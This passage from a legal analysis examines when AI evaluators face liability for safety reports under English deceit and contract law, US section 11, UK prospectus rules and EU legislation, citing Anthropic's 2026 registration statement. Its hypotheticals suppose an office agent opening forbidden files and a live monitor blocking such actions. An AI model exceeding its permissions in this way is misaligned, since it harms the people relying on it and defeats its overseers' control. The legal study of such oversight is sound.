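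Accountants also ask outsiders to sign a "hold harmless" letter before seeing a report, agreeing that the accountants owe them no duty. A venture fund that accepts such terms to get access to a data room has probably given up its claim, since an English court is unlikely to find the terms unreasonable between professionals.

### Enforcing the developer's contract with the evaluator

A hospital with no letter may be able to enforce a term of the developer's contract under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. The third party need not exist when the contract is signed, so a term in favour of hospitals that deploy the agent could benefit one that opens two years later.

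If the contract expressly lets hospitals enforce the term, a hospital only has to prove breach and loss. Otherwise it must also show that the term purports to benefit it. In *Dolphin Maritime v Sveriges* (2009), the judge held that an outsider does not qualify merely because it would be better off if the parties kept their promises. A promise to test the agent carefully is mainly for the developer's benefit, but a promise to supply a report on which hospitals can base their purchases is much closer to what the Act requires. The evaluator would then have to show that the parties did not intend hospitals to enforce it.

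According to its official summary, the Act also gives the evaluator defences. If the developer supplied the wrong version for testing, the evaluator can generally raise that against the hospital too. Any liability cap in the contract also applies to the hospital, and when the hospital sues under the Act for financial loss, section 7 prevents it from challenging the cap under the 1977 Act's reasonableness test. A hospital with a good negligence claim might do better not to sue on the contract.

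### An evaluator that lies

The tort of deceit covers a false statement whose maker knew it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a Plymouth tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed the Board of Trade's consent. The directors thought this was a formality, but the Board largely refused. The House of Lords held that the directors were not liable for deceit because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

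An evaluator that misreads its logs is in much the same position as those directors, but one that reports 2,000 test runs after carrying out 200 has lied. An evaluator may also be liable if it renews a certificate for a new version without examining that version or caring whether the findings still hold. Leaving out a bad result can be deceit if it makes the rest of the report misleading.

To prove deceit, the claimant usually has to show that a single person was dishonest. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), the court refused to combine one person's innocent statement with another's knowledge that it was untrue. Suppose the evaluator's tester saw the agent open 40 forbidden files, but a colleague who didn't know this wrote that it had opened none. The hospital would struggle to prove deceit unless somebody had deliberately kept this from the colleague.

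The purpose of the statement matters in deceit too, because the liar must have intended the claimant, or a class that includes the claimant, to act on it. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), a man who bought shares on the market after reading a false prospectus lost his claim because the directors had written the prospectus for people subscribing for new shares. Someone who bought a developer's shares because of a dishonest safety report would face the same objection, unless the evaluator had meant to push up the share price.

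Damages for deceit can be much higher than damages for negligence. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a firm paid about £23 million for shares in Ferranti after being lied to about rival bidders. An unrelated fraud at Ferranti then came to light and the share price collapsed. The House of Lords awarded the firm about £10.8 million, although most of that loss had nothing to do with the lie.

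The fund paid £50 million for shares worth £38 million, then lost another £8 million in a slump. It could expect at most £12 million in damages for negligence, but might recover the whole £20 million for deceit if it had no chance to sell before the slump. A disclaimer would not protect an evaluator that lied, and the fund's own carelessness would not reduce the award. However, professional insurance commonly excludes the insured's own dishonesty, so the evaluator might be unable to pay.

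American investors can sue under a federal counterpart, Rule 10b-5, which also requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Someone who bought shares on a stock market may not need to have read the statement, because courts can presume that the price in an efficient market reflected it.

### Experts under section 11

Investors can sue under section 11 of the US Securities Act 1933 without proving dishonesty or carelessness. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement contains a material falsehood or omission when it takes effect, people who bought the registered shares without knowing this can sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrote the sale.

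The section also lets them sue accountants, engineers, appraisers and any other expert "whose profession gives authority" to a statement. An expert is liable only if the registration statement names them, with their consent, as having prepared or certified part of it or a report used in connection with it. The liability covers only that part or report.

The investor usually doesn't have to prove that it read the statement. To avoid liability, the expert must show that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what it wrote. Damages are based mainly on how far the shares have fallen below the price the investor paid, capped at the offering price, less any fall that the defendant proves had another cause. The investor must also trace its shares to the registration statement, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v Pirani* (2023), and this is often impossible once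 unregistered shares trade alongside registered ones.

No court appears to have decided whether an AI evaluator is an expert for this purpose, but one that tests models for a living probably is. Its opinions would have some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. An evaluator could use this defence for a statement such as "we think the risk is low", but not for a false statement that it had tested the current version.

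### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states on its cover that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors therefore depend on the people who are liable for it. According to Anthropic (2026), the statement took effect on 18 November, the company priced the shares at $83 the same day, and the sale of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion, closed two days later.

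An evaluator that had agreed to be an expert would have taken on a very large risk. If a false finding in its part of the statement later lowered the share price by a tenth, the buyers' combined loss would be about $9.4 billion. The risk also grew shortly before the sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed to sell 825 million shares for at most $78 each. A day later the company was selling 980 million at $83, which increased the value of the offering by over a quarter, even without the underwriters' option to buy more.

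Anthropic has named SecureBio as an evaluator, as well as METR and Accenture. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) lists only two consents among the 33 exhibits to the October filing, both from auditors. A company must file the written consent of anyone it names as an expert in the filing, so no evaluator seems to have agreed to that role when Anthropic first filed. Later amendments could have added a consent, so an investor's lawyer would need to check the consents and the "Experts" section in the version that took effect.

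A developer can also write about evaluators without making them liable. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as committing Anthropic to having embedded evaluators. If a statement about those arrangements were false, Anthropic would be responsible for it.

The amendment of 2 November shows how a developer can present a finding as its own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic attributed the warning to internal estimates and its expectations for future models. METR was investigating the same subject and published its findings three days later. If Anthropic had quoted METR as an expert in support of the warning, it would have needed METR's written consent. The SEC's staff generally do not require consent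 when a company considers an outsider's report but presents the conclusion as its own.

Section 11 covers only what the company puts in its registration statement or uses in connection with it. METR's reports did not become part of that statement just because they came out during the share sale. Going by the dates in METR's *Updates*, one review of the August risk report appeared six days before the first filing and the other thirteen days before the statement took effect, and investors could read both.

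Credit rating agencies have shown how evaluators might react to expert liability. Until 2010, an SEC rule let companies quote ratings in registration statements without making the agencies liable as experts. Congress abolished the exemption, and the agencies refused to consent to being quoted. Sales of some bonds backed by car loans and other debts stalled, because SEC rules required their issuers to disclose the ratings. The SEC's staff responded by letting the issuers omit the ratings.

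### The UK prospectus rule

The UK's current regime, the Public Offers and Admissions to Trading Regulations 2024, took full effect in January 2026. Anyone responsible for a prospectus must compensate people who acquire the shares and lose money because the prospectus contains an untrue or misleading statement or omits information the law requires. A defendant has a defence if it made proper enquiries and reasonably believed the statement was true.

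People who accept responsibility in the prospectus, or who authorise its contents, are also responsible for it, and an expert can do either for just one part. An evaluator that consents to its report being included as an expert's report would normally be authorising that part. Merely advising the developer on the wording would not make the evaluator responsible.

The regulations make it harder to establish liability for forward-looking statements that the prospectus properly labels. The investor must prove that the person responsible knew the statement was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about it. An evaluator's forecast of how a model will behave might qualify, but a count of how often the model opened forbidden files would not.

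Neither the British regime nor section 11 helps the venture fund that read the report in a data room, because private funding rounds normally need no prospectus or registration statement.

### The EU rule on credit ratings

In 2013 the EU gave investors a direct claim against credit rating agencies. Article 35a of its regulation on the agencies applies if an agency breaches a listed regulatory duty, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affects a rating. An investor must show that it reasonably relied on the rating when deciding to buy, keep or sell the rated product, and that the breach caused its loss. The investor does not have to show that the agency knew who would read the rating.

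This overrides the limit in *Caparo*, but the claimant must prove more than ordinary carelessness by the agency. The British regulations that give effect to the article define gross negligence as recklessness by senior management, which is close to deceit. Standard & Poor's had to compensate the Australian councils for its careless use of ABN Amro's volatility figure, but that carelessness might not amount to gross negligence under this definition.

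The regulation also discourages financial institutions from relying mechanically on ratings, so a large fund must show that it used some judgement of its own. But the regulation requires courts to consider how little an investor can see of an agency's internal work. An agency can limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it.

Article 35a does not cover AI evaluators, because a judgement that an agent stays within its permissions is not a credit rating. Legislators could copy it, but they would first need to define the duties that evaluators could be liable for breaching. Rating agencies already had detailed rules on conflicts of interest, methods and record-keeping when the EU gave investors a claim, whereas frontier AI evaluators have no rules as complete.

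### Insurance under the EU's AI Act

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires a notified body, the Act's term for a certifier, to carry "appropriate liability insurance" unless its government assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum amount, and it gives an injured patient or a disappointed hospital no right to claim. They would have to claim under national law, as the women with PIP implants did.

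The insurance requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, but it will have little effect until developers need certificates. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An evaluator such as METR does not need this insurance for its work on frontier models, because it is not acting as a notified body.

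### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. She must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, though courts can presume some of this if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

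The directive makes manufacturers liable, including makers of defective components. Importers, some other businesses in the supply chain, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable. An evaluator that tests a system and reports on it is none of these. Someone who puts their name on a product and presents themselves as its manufacturer also counts as a manufacturer, but a certifier's badge does not normally suggest that the certifier made the software.

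An evaluator that does more than report could be in a different position. Components include digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. Suppose the evaluator also runs a live monitor that blocks the office agent's forbidden actions, and the developer builds that monitor into the agent. If the monitor fails, an injured patient could argue that the evaluator made a defective component. The "living assessments" that Brundage and colleagues want might therefore carry a liability risk that a written report does not, at least if the monitoring controls the product as well as observing it.

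Neither the investor nor the hospital can claim under the directive for its own loss, because only individuals can claim. They can do so for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. The directive does not apply in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability on producers there, but it is doubtful whether software supplied by itself counts as a product under that Act.

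### Suing the developer

Most claimants will do better to sue the developer first. If the developer warranted in its contract with the hospital that the agent would stay within its permissions, the hospital can sue for breach of that warranty without proving that the developer was careless.

Without a warranty, the hospital may have a claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. If a false statement by the developer persuaded the hospital to sign the contract, the developer must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The developer's best evidence of reasonable grounds may be the evaluator's report, so a developer that honestly trusted a reputable evaluator could escape liability even though the same report misled the hospital. The hospital would then have only a doubtful negligence claim against the evaluator.

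Someone who subscribes for shares directly from the developer can use the 1967 Act too, but someone who buys on the stock market cannot, because their contract is with another investor. If the shares are listed in London, that buyer may have a statutory claim over misleading statements the company published, but must generally prove that a senior manager knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. In America, section 11 makes the company itself liable even if it took every care.

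Warnings to investors weaken some of these claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder would struggle to claim that Anthropic had failed to disclose that possibility, but the warning would be a weak defence to a claim that the company had misdescribed a particular test.

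### When the developer asks the evaluator to contribute

A developer that has compensated the hospital may want the evaluator to bear part of the cost. If the developer has a contract with the evaluator, it can sue for breach, and no question about third parties arises. But the contract may exclude such claims, and an evaluator that tested the agent on its own initiative has no contract with the developer.

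The developer can then claim a contribution from the evaluator under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 only if the evaluator is also liable to the hospital for the same damage. The developer therefore has to prove what the hospital would have had to prove in its own claim against the evaluator. That includes a duty of care, unless the evaluator is liable to the hospital on another basis, such as a reliance letter.

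In *Eastgate v Lindsey Morden* (2001), the buyer of a company sued the seller because the seller's warranties about the business were untrue. The Court of Appeal allowed the seller to seek a contribution from accountants who had investigated the company for the buyer. Those accountants owed the buyer a duty because they had a contract with it, but an evaluator hired by a developer usually has no contract with the hospital.

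Suppose the developer pays the hospital £4 million, and a judge thinks the evaluator should bear a quarter of it. If the evaluator owed the hospital a duty, the developer recovers £1 million. If a reliance letter had capped the evaluator's liability to the hospital at £500,000, the developer recovers at most that amount. If a disclaimer would have defeated the hospital's claim, the developer recovers nothing. The developer would almost certainly also recover nothing for compensation it had paid to stock-market investors, because *Caparo* would have defeated their claim against the evaluator.
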